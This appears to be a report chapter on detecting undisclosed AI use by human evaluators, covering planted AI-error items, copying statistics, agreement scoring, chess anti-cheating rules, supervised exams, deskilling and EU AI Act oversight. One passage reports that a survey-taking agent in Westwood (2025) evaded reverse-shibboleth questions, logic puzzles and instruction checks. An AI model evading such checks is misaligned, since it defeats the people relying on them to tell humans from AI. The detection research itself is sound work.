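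Mistakes are more informative on a task with many possible wrong answers, such as finding the first faulty step in a ten-step solution. If an evaluator only marks answers as correct or incorrect, there is just one way to be wrong, so every mistake she makes on items the AI gets wrong matches the AI's. The employer can then only check whether she does worse on those items than on equally hard ones that the AI gets right.

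Errors in the answer key are a serious danger because selecting items where the AI and the key disagree also selects items where the key is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 2% of candidate items and the key on 1%, about a third of the disagreements come from errors in the key. An expert who answers such an item correctly matches the AI's supposed mistake and appears to have copied the AI. Experts should therefore recheck the key for every item the employer selects.

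Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, offer a statistical way to find candidates. They compared 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test, and did the same with a 40-question university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For each question, they fitted the formula

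$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R\,G$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, $R$ is the score on all the other questions, and $G$ is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If a chatbot is less likely to be right than a student with the same score on the rest of the test, the question is a candidate. On one chemistry question, 92% of students were right and only 48% of chatbot runs. On another, the figures were 78% and 37%. Two chemistry teaching experts attributed the chatbots' difficulties to diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

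To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeated the analysis 50 times. It never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions more than 10% of the time. All three were poor at separating strong students from weak ones, and the researchers recommend dropping such questions. Their method scores answers only as right or wrong, so an employer would still need to check whether the chatbots chose the same wrong option. Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than twenty students, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

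### An illustration with 30 items

Suppose a company plants 30 items on which a popular AI is wrong, and honest experts choose the AI's wrong answer 20% of the time. On average, an honest expert should match 6 of the AI's 30 mistakes, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.2$. One evaluator matches 15 of them, so

$$z = \frac{15-6}{2.2} \approx 4.1$$

Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) proposed a test that uses the exact distribution of matches. Under that distribution, an honest expert in this example would reach 15 matches about once in 4,300 tries. On a bell curve, a result that rare has a z-score of only 3.5. Approximating the match counts with a bell curve would put the figure at about once in 50,000 tries, but the approximation is poor for 30 items with a 20% chance of a match on each. A company that tested 10,000 honest experts should expect about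 two of them to reach 15 matches.

The result also depends heavily on the 20% figure, which is an average across experts. An honest expert who gives the AI's wrong answer 30% of the time would match it on 15 or more items in about one in 60 tests. The company should therefore measure how much supervised experts vary as well as their average.

Even if the evaluator did use an AI, 15 matches don't show how much she used it. She may have copied three eighths of the items from the tested AI and done the others herself, or copied all of them from a rival AI that makes half of the same mistakes. Light use will usually go undetected, since someone who copies one item in ten would match on 8.4 items on average and reach 15 matches less than 1% of the time.

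### Why an honest evaluator might share an AI's mistakes

Experts and AI models sometimes make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. Romero and colleagues similarly note that students with similar educations often give similar answers. Zeinfeld and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the chatbots they tested did well on several questions designed to catch common student misconceptions. But earlier research found that AI models' mistakes were moderately similar to students' mistakes, and neither result concerns professional experts.

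Lawful use of AI can have the same effect. An evaluator who spent two years studying with a chatbot may believe some of the false things it told her. If she repeats them in her unaided work, no copying statistic can distinguish those answers from copied ones. The supervised experts used for comparison should therefore have studied with AI about as much as the evaluators have. As more people learn this way, the honest match rate will probably rise above the 20% in the example, which will weaken the test.

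The company also doesn't know which AI an evaluator might have used, but this matters less when different models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, an even higher rate than Kim and colleagues found on general questions. However, a question is only useful if the evaluator's AI gets it wrong, and for 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right. To find 30 questions that all 15 miss, the company would need to start with nearly 1,900 similar ones. It could instead compare each evaluator with several models separately, but using the highest z-score from five comparisons can make the false-alarm rate up to five times as high.

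### Items wear out

Evaluators can pass planted items to one another, and an item that gets into a model's training data may stop fooling the model. New models also stop making old mistakes. Sorenson and Hanson's *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on nearly 1,000 questions from five semesters of exams. According to Inside Higher Ed, the chatbot got nearly every difficult question right and nearly every easy one wrong, a pattern so unusual that the paper's detection method identified it with nearly 100% accuracy. The pattern came from one early chatbot, so the method may not be as accurate on later ones.

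The chatbots that Zeinfeld and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and its predecessor GPT-4o, split into weaker older models and stronger newer ones. The newer ones may have seen some of the questions in training, but either way those questions no longer catch them. A company has to retest its questions whenever a popular model changes, and compare each evaluator's work with the answers of the models available on the day she did it.

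Eventually there may be too few items that the AI gets wrong. GPT-6 Astra missed only 2% of the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, so an employer would need about 1,500 such problems to find 30 that it gets wrong. If the AI is right on every item that anyone can check, there are no AI mistakes to compare with the evaluator's. The evaluator might still be better than the AI at judging matters with no agreed answer, such as whether an explanation is clear, but known-answer items can't show that.

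### Traps based on other AI habits

Survey researchers have tried traps that exploit other differences between people and AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked participants on Prolific and MTurk for the shape of a red ball. Of those they suspected of using AI, 80.4% answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6% of the others answered "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

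These differences may exaggerate how well the questions detect AI. Xu and Malkin had no proof of who used it, so they relied on copying, pasting and admissions to identify suspects. Of the 46 suspects, 41 came from MTurk, while nearly all the other workers came from Prolific, so the answers may partly reflect differences between the two groups. A geometry teacher who didn't use AI might also answer "sphere".

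Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered an ordinary comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. An employer that plants only quick multiple-choice items could similarly miss an evaluator who uses AI for the long tasks.

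Rilla and colleagues tested their nine survey-taking agents with a picture that showed only a duck, drawn in the style of the famous illusion that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. An agent failed when it said the picture was the illusion. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 43% and averaged about 14%. Five agents, including the one that failed most often, worked from the page's code without seeing the picture, so they may have guessed. Among the four that could see it, failure rates ranged from 0% to 25%.

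Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes another kind of trap, the "reverse shibboleth" question, which an AI can easily answer but most people can't. A contract lawyer who correctly answers an obscure question about virology has probably had help. But an AI can withhold the correct answer. The agent in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) evaded questions of this type, as well as logic puzzles and instruction checks. Items that the AI gets wrong are harder to evade, because it has no correct answer to give.

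### When evaluators agree because they asked the same AI

Companies often have no answer key, so they compare evaluators with one another and treat agreement as a sign of quality. This works fairly well when people judge independently, since two competent people will tend to agree on the truth, but it fails if most of them consult the same AI.

Suppose five people mark answers as correct or incorrect. Four copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, and the fifth works alone and is right 80% of the time. The copiers always agree with each other. If the fifth person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, she agrees with the copiers 74% of the time. Each copier's average agreement with the other four is 93.5%. A company that ranked the five by average agreement would therefore put its only independent evaluator last.

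In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators agreed completely on 8% of excerpts when they worked alone and on 38% when the software had filled in GPT-4's labels for them. As a kind of known-answer check, each person's batch of 20 excerpts included two extra ones with labels that at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed on. People failed 11.6% of these checks, with or without AI suggestions. Easy items can catch inattentive annotators, but these didn't show how strongly the AI had influenced the labels.

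Some researchers already treat high agreement as a warning sign. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers cited high similarity between workers' answers as a sign.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found a way to give credit only for agreement that the AI's answers don't explain. The company labels the items with an AI and groups together those that got the same AI label. In the simplest case, with two possible labels, an evaluator's score in each group is

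$$S = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree across different items})$$

where both terms compare her with another evaluator. Suppose the AI prefers answer A in a group of comparisons. Honest experts prefer A in 80% of them and agree with one another 90% of the time. If the company compares one expert's verdict on one item with another's verdict on a different item, they will agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, so the score is 22 points. Two people who copy the AI always answer A. They agree 100% of the time in both cases, and their score is zero.

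Zhang and colleagues tested this on existing human labels, replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the average AUROC for telling the cheats from the original workers. The middle column is for an older method that subtracts agreement across different items and uses no AI labels.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Agreement beyond the AI's labels |
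|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Plain agreement did badly throughout. For comments, the older method was nearly as good as the new one, so the AI labels added little. The labels helped much more with preferences between AI answers, the task closest to an evaluator's work.

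These results come from favourable conditions, because the company's own labels and the simulated cheats' labels both came from GPT-4. If two people copy a different AI, their labels can agree in ways that GPT-4's labels don't explain, and they may get credit for independent judgement. Even two runs of the same AI agree in some ways that a third run doesn't explain. Some of the original workers may also have been cheating. The method depends on honest people agreeing on something the AI misses, which may happen less often as AI models improve.

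### What passing and failing mean

An evaluator who correctly answers items that popular AI models get wrong has shown judgement that those models lack. She may have worked alone, noticed that a chatbot's answer was wrong, used a better AI or asked a colleague. Passing therefore doesn't prove unaided skill, but in each case her work is useful to the company as a check on those popular models.

The company has to count her correct answers as well as her matches with the AI. Someone who knows about the test could ask a chatbot and choose a different answer, which would give few matches but also few correct answers. The set also needs items that the AI gets right, or someone who distrusts every AI verdict could look like an expert. If she correctly answers 24 of 30 items that the AI gets wrong, the company can estimate that she catches about 80% of such errors, with a margin of roughly 14 percentage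 points. That estimate applies to errors like the planted ones, which are probably easier to check than most.

An evaluator who fails by matching 15 of the AI's mistakes may have copied them, learned them from a chatbot, or had trouble with the same hard questions. Any of these is a reason not to rely on her as an independent check on that AI, but only copying could be misconduct, and only if the rules forbade it. She should get a chance to show her ability under conditions that rule out help. Colombia's national exams use copying statistics in a similar way. When many students in an exam room have suspiciously similar answers, everyone in the room must retake the test under stricter supervision, as Romero and colleagues describe.

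## Supervised tests and what they certify

A supervised test is taken under conditions that physically prevent outside help. Colombia's strict retests and well-guarded chess tournaments are examples. If officials can be confident that a player had no access to an engine, they don't have to work out from the moves whether the player used one.

### Keeping engines out of the playing hall

FIDE's security rules go back to a committee it set up with the Association of Chess Professionals in 2013. In its *Proposal* (2014), the FIDE/ACP Anti-Cheating Committee wrote that cheating was less widespread than one might think, but it still asked players to give up some convenience and privacy. Under the Laws of Chess due to take effect that July, a player who brought a phone into the venue would lose the game even if no one could show that the player had used it, since use is much harder to prove than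 possession. The arbiter could also have a player's clothes and bags searched, in private and by someone of the same gender. Because many amateurs come to a game straight from work, the committee suggested letting them bring a phone into the venue as long as they did not carry it during play.

Since November 2024, FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) have divided tournaments into three levels. The maximum level includes FIDE's world events and any tournament with prizes above €100,000. Organisers at these events need a team of specialists with no other official role, roughly one for every 50 or 100 players depending on the event. The team scans players, checks some of them at random or after their games, and inspects the venue regularly. The middle level includes national championships and tournaments where players can qualify for the grandmaster title.

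Most ordinary tournaments fall into the lowest level, where the arbiter can also serve as the fair play officer and a single security measure, such as a hand-held metal detector, is enough. At first, the rules were mandatory only for FIDE's own world events and tournaments that it funds. Ratings from weekend tournaments are therefore earned under much weaker supervision than ratings from world championships.

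Each measure closes off some ways of getting help and leaves others open:

| Measure | Blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detector at the entrance | Most phones carried on the body | A phone that someone hid in the building earlier |
| Non-linear scanner, which finds electronic circuits | Devices that are switched off | Signals from another person |
| Signal detector | Devices that are transmitting | A phone running an engine offline |
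| Delayed broadcast | Helpers following the game from outside | Helpers in the hall, and the player's own device |
| Separate areas for players and spectators | Gestures and whispered moves | Help from officials or other players |

The phone in Shevchenko's case was in a toilet, where a scan at the entrance could not have found it. Broadcast delays also work less well in difficult positions, where help is worth most. The organisers of the 2022 tournament in St. Louis added a 15-minute delay after Carlsen withdrew, so a helper at home would usually see a position only after the player had moved. In a difficult position, however, a player may think for more than 15 minutes and could still receive help in time.

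Officials can use statistics to decide whom to search. This is a sensible use of a screening score because a mistaken search takes a few minutes of an honest player's time. Under the plan for the 2018 Chess Olympiad, a team event, Regan's program would check every game, and officials would give suspicious cases priority for physical checks. According to FIDE's *2018 Batumi Chess Olympiad* (2018), officials would also check about ten other players per section after each round. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* go further by having officials ask randomly chosen players to walk through a scanner during a game.

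Reuters reported that at the 2026 Candidates Tournament in Cyprus, Nakamura complained about officials scanning players before and after games, and called the measures "complete nonsense". An opinion piece by the chess company World Chess argues that a metal detector can't solve the problem, because nobody can tell from a brilliant move whether the player found it through long study or received it from a buzzing device in a shoe. But the difficulty of detecting help from the moves is a reason to search players for devices.

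It is hard to know how often someone gets past the checks. According to Firstpost, players at a Freestyle Chess event in Paris went through airport-style scanners and fair play officers then tracked them by hand, but the arbiter Gerhard Bertagnolli said they could never guarantee 100% detection. An employer that runs supervised tests could estimate how often people get past its checks by paying volunteers to try to smuggle in a phone. If 20 volunteers tried and none succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

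### Cameras at home, and what a face proves

In online chess, the arbiter has to supervise a room that the player controls. FIDE's online rules allow organisers to require a camera, a view of the player's surroundings, a shared screen and a check of the computer's Task Manager, which lists running programs. FIDE's 2024 regulations still apply these rules to official online events. Screen sharing makes it risky to run an engine in another window, but none of the four measures detects a phone propped up just outside the camera's view.

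The rules partly make up for this by separating decisions about a player's result from the question of whether the player cheated. Organisers can hold back prizes until the statistical checks are complete, and a tournament's regulations can allow disqualification without a finding of cheating. Such a penalty does not extend to over-the-board chess unless there is more evidence.

FIDE treats having someone else play in one's place as a separate offence, which it calls identity theft. Facial recognition addresses this offence, and Timur Turlov, the head of Kazakhstan's chess federation and founder of a financial company, proposed it in a debate before FIDE's presidential election in September 2026. World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating* quotes him as saying, "It's face recognition. It's the simplest solution and it's banking-quality identification."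 He wanted to limit each competitive player to one account and check professionals against pictures of them. He also wanted FIDE to develop an AI system for detecting cheating, but conceded that no system would eliminate cheating. ChessBase's *Timur Turlov elected President of FIDE* (2026) reports that he won the election on 26 September, so he can now pursue the idea.

A face check can confirm who is sitting at the computer but not who is choosing the moves. It would help data companies fight the black market in evaluators' accounts, especially if they repeated it at random times so that the owner couldn't log in and then hand over the keyboard to someone else. It wouldn't have caught Maria, the chemist who pasted forty answers into a chatbot, because she was using her own account and her face would have matched every time.

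### Why exam bodies went back to test centres

Several professional bodies have recently concluded that they can't secure exams taken at home. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, stopped selling most remote versions of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025. It moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* list exceptions for countries without a centre and for one diploma in sustainability.

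ACCA's official explanation is only that "technology evolves", and it doesn't mention AI. But chief executive Helen Brand told the Financial Times that cheating systems were becoming more sophisticated faster than the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA found online tests too difficult to police given the AI tools available. One student described a simple method to the Financial Times, in which a friend had photographed the questions and given them to a chatbot.

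The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which many American law schools use to select students, also moved to in-person testing in August 2026. Krinsky gives the test's security and integrity as one reason in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. The change came after a cheating scandal in mainland China, according to the title of ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. These decisions show how little the organisations trust remote supervision, but not how much cheating it misses.

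Australian universities face a harder version of the problem, because they assess much of their students' work through essays and projects that can't be completed in an exam hall. The national regulator, TEQSA, requires universities to ensure that students demonstrate what a degree says they have learned. In guidance commissioned by TEQSA, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". They recommend redesigning assessment rather than relying mainly on detection. A university can permit AI, set tasks where AI use makes no difference to what the student has to demonstrate, or supervise students. They warn that permitting any AI use usually means permitting it for the whole task.

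The guidance describes two main ways to organise supervision, and a mix of the two. A university can require at least one supervised task in every subject and fail anyone who doesn't pass it. This is quick to introduce, but it relies on dozens of tasks all being secure, and it may push teachers towards exams that can't measure complex abilities. The alternative is to place fewer supervised assessments at important points across the degree. This needs much more coordination and suits fixed professional degrees better than flexible ones.

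Lodge and colleagues did not intend their advice to be binding, but pressure on universities is growing. In its July 2025 slides, *TAFE Talks*, the regulator TEQSA said it planned to consider how institutions manage the risk when it decides on their registration and accreditation. In *From Compass to Map*, Lodge expected TEQSA to move to a regulatory approach in 2026. He also warned that a return to exams could confirm what students have learned without helping them retain it.

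A company has the same choice when it tests evaluators. It can test each specialty separately, so that a chemist needs one certificate for organic chemistry and another for biochemistry, or it can set a few larger supervised tasks that resemble the whole job. Either way, most daily work stays unsupervised, and the company judges skill from the small part it watched.

### What a score certifies

A supervised score is evidence of what a person could do on that day, with those tasks and under those conditions. It also has a margin of error, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different score. If a person gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the usual 95% margin is approximately

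$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For someone who gets 80% right on 50 items, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}$, or about 11 percentage points, so their accuracy over many such items could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. On 200 items the margin is about 5.5 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take more than 1,500 items. The margins of Intrinsic Performance Ratings in chess shrink just as slowly.

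These margins matter most near the pass mark. Suppose a company requires 80% on 50 items. A person with a long-run accuracy of 75% will pass about 26% of the time, and one with 85% will fail about 12% of the time. With 200 items, these rates fall to about 6% and 2%. Retakes undo much of the benefit of a strict pass mark. If the company allows three attempts at the 50-item version, the person with 75% accuracy has about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

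The formula also assumes that the test items are a random sample of the work. If the job involves judging long reports, adding a thousand short questions with clear answers to a test made up of such questions would shrink the margin of error without making the test more relevant. Rubric writers are particularly hard to test for this reason. A company could have them write two or three rubrics under supervision and then explain to an expert why they included each criterion, which would measure the right skill, though less precisely.

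The help a test allows also determines what it certifies. A person who will write answer keys should take it without AI. Someone who will approve an agent's actions should take it with the agent, reviewing a set of proposals, some with planted errors.

### When the supervised score is lower

Suppose an evaluator marks 88% of 150 items correctly at home and 72% of 150 similar items in a test centre. Across both sets she is right 80% of the time, so

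$$z = \frac{0.88 - 0.72}{\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{150}\right)}} = \frac{0.16}{0.046} \approx 3.5$$

If she were equally accurate in both places, a drop this large would happen by chance only about once in 3,800 comparisons, so her accuracy very probably does differ between them. Undisclosed AI help at home could explain the difference, but so could nerves, time pressure, harder supervised items, or the lack of the reference books and search engine she is allowed to use at home.

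A company can estimate how much exam conditions affect scores by testing a group of evaluators twice under supervision, once under exam conditions and once at an ordinary pace with their usual permitted tools. Suppose honest people score 5 points lower on average under exam conditions. The unexplained part of her drop is then 11 points, and the z-score falls to 2.4, which would occur by chance in about one in 115 comparisons. The effect of exam conditions also varies from person to person. If its standard deviation is 4 points, the z-score falls to 1.8, and about one honest evaluator in 28 would show a drop at least as large.

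The most useful next step is therefore another supervised session, with the permitted tools and no time limit. If she scores close to 88%, the exam conditions probably caused the drop, and the company should trust the new result more because the conditions are closer to those of the job. If she stays near 72%, AI help becomes a more likely explanation, although someone who freezes whenever a supervisor is present would also score low. Either way, the company learns something about her skill without having to prove what she did at home.

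The comparison is also unlikely to detect light AI use. If she is right 72% of the time alone and takes one answer in ten from an AI that is right 95% of the time, her home score rises by about 2 points. With 150 items in each place, that rise is too small to distinguish from luck.

### How long a certificate stays true

Skill can fade, and using AI may speed this up. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology), a retrospective study of four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the doctor had the AI, so the clinics still did some colonoscopies without it.

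The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop can't be put down to inexperience.

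Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but it is much less clear that the AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and the patients before and after were different people. Critics pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. A decline in the doctors' unaided skill would not easily explain that result, which suggests that workload or a different mix of patients also played a part.

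Still, an employer would need to do much as the study did and measure unaided work before and after people get used to AI. The study does not establish how quickly skill fades, so any interval between retests is partly a guess. If three months can make a difference, a two-year-old certificate is weak evidence of the current unaided skill of an evaluator who has used AI every day since.

Measuring unaided skill also requires people who will work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment with software developers that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that some developers no longer wanted to take part, and that 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150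 in an earlier experiment, which probably added to the reluctance.

People who are unwilling to work without AI may still be able to, but their reluctance distorts the measurements because the tasks that remain are the ones people don't mind doing by hand. Data companies would face the same problem when recruiting experts to calibrate test items. The volunteers might be unusually confident without AI, which would set the standard too high and make everyone else look worse than they are. Companies should probably collect unaided results now, while plenty of experts can still provide them, and pay enough to attract people who would prefer to use AI.

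### What EU law asks of overseers

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that makes a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it share responsibility for the competence of its overseers. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires makers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

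Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose competent overseers and give them the support they need. Neither article specifies a test, a pass mark or an interval for retesting, so an organisation could perhaps satisfy the competence requirement with a training course and a CV.

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The EU had planned to apply them to the first group from August 2026. Contractors who grade answers to train a model aren't overseers in the Act's sense unless they also oversee a high-risk system in use, so most evaluators at data companies fall outside these articles.

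The list in Article 14 would still make a reasonable outline for a test. Someone who can recognise the system's typical mistakes and override them has shown most of the abilities it describes. A supervised session in which candidates use the actual system, with some errors planted, would test those abilities much better than a general exam on AI.

### A scheme of tests and repeats

A company that needs evaluators who can work without AI help could combine a supervised entry test with periodic retests and random supervised repeats of past work. The entry test shows whether an evaluator had the skill at the start, and the retests show whether she still has it. In the repeats, she marks again, under supervision, some of the items she marked at home, so only the repeats bear directly on her ordinary work.

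Repeating the same items ensures that a drop in score isn't due to a harder set. Suppose an evaluator marked 53 of 60 items correctly at home but only 43 when she repeats them under supervision, having changed 13 correct marks to wrong ones and 3 wrong marks to correct ones. An honest evaluator also changes some marks, but if she is as accurate as before, the changes should go in both directions about equally. At least 13 of the 16 changes would then be from correct to wrong about once in 94 tries. Remembering some of her earlier marks should narrow the gap, so memory is not a good explanation for a large one. Exam conditions could still explain it, so the company should give her the same time and permitted tools as she had at home.

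One such result is too weak to support an accusation, but the company can learn much more about its workforce as a whole from random repeats. If 50 randomly chosen evaluators each repeat 40 items in a month, the company has 2,000 pairs of marks and can estimate the average drop to within about 3 percentage points. That would indicate whether it has a widespread problem, without it having to judge any individual.

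The cost depends mostly on how long each item takes. Suppose a company has 1,000 evaluators who earn $45 an hour, the rate Mercor offered Katya, and mark an item in three minutes. Suppose also that a test-centre seat and supervisor cost another $25 an hour. All of these figures except the pay are made up.

| Part of the scheme | Sessions per year | Hours each | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test or annual retest, 100 items | 1,000 | 5 | $350,000 |
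| Random repeats, 40 items | 600 | 2 | $84,000 |

If each evaluator works 1,000 hours a year, the $434,000 total is about 1% of their pay. For a contractor who stays only 100 hours, the entry test alone costs about 8% of their pay. If each item takes an hour, a 100-item test costs $7,000 per person, so the company will have to accept a much shorter test with a wider margin. Companies may do better to reserve full testing for people whose mistakes do the most damage, such as those who write answer keys and rubrics. They could also share the cost by accepting one another's certificates, as employers do with accountancy exams.

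A few hours in a test centre may intrude less on privacy than software that monitors an evaluator's computer all year. Staff can check passports at the door without storing face scans. If the centre records the session, it could follow FIDE's online rules, which limit access to the chief arbiter and a few others who might need the recording, and require the organiser to delete it after a year unless a case has begun. The rules also direct organisers to take legal advice on privacy and child safeguarding before asking players to show their homes.

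Exclusion is the hardest drawback to reduce. A test centre is difficult to reach for people who live far away, care for someone at home or have certain disabilities. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports that after ACCA announced its decision, many students hoped it would invest in more centres. Data companies recruit in many countries, so a strict rule could exclude the evaluators who know less common languages or local law.

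Exam bodies make exceptions for people who can't easily use a test centre. The LSAT allows remote testing, with a human supervisor watching live, for people who live more than 180 miles from a centre or have a medical need that a centre can't meet. Britain's actuaries may ask to sit remotely if no centre is suitable, according to IFoA's *April 2026 exam booking process* (2025). But every exception also gives people a chance to cheat, and ACCA cancels the result of anyone who takes an exam in a different country from the one they booked.

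A data company could pay for evaluators to travel to a supervised test, or send a supervisor to a library or university near them. Where neither is possible, it could test them remotely and say so on the certificate, so that anyone relying on it knows the supervision was weaker. It could also give remotely tested evaluators work that allows AI, since that work doesn't require proof of what they can do alone.
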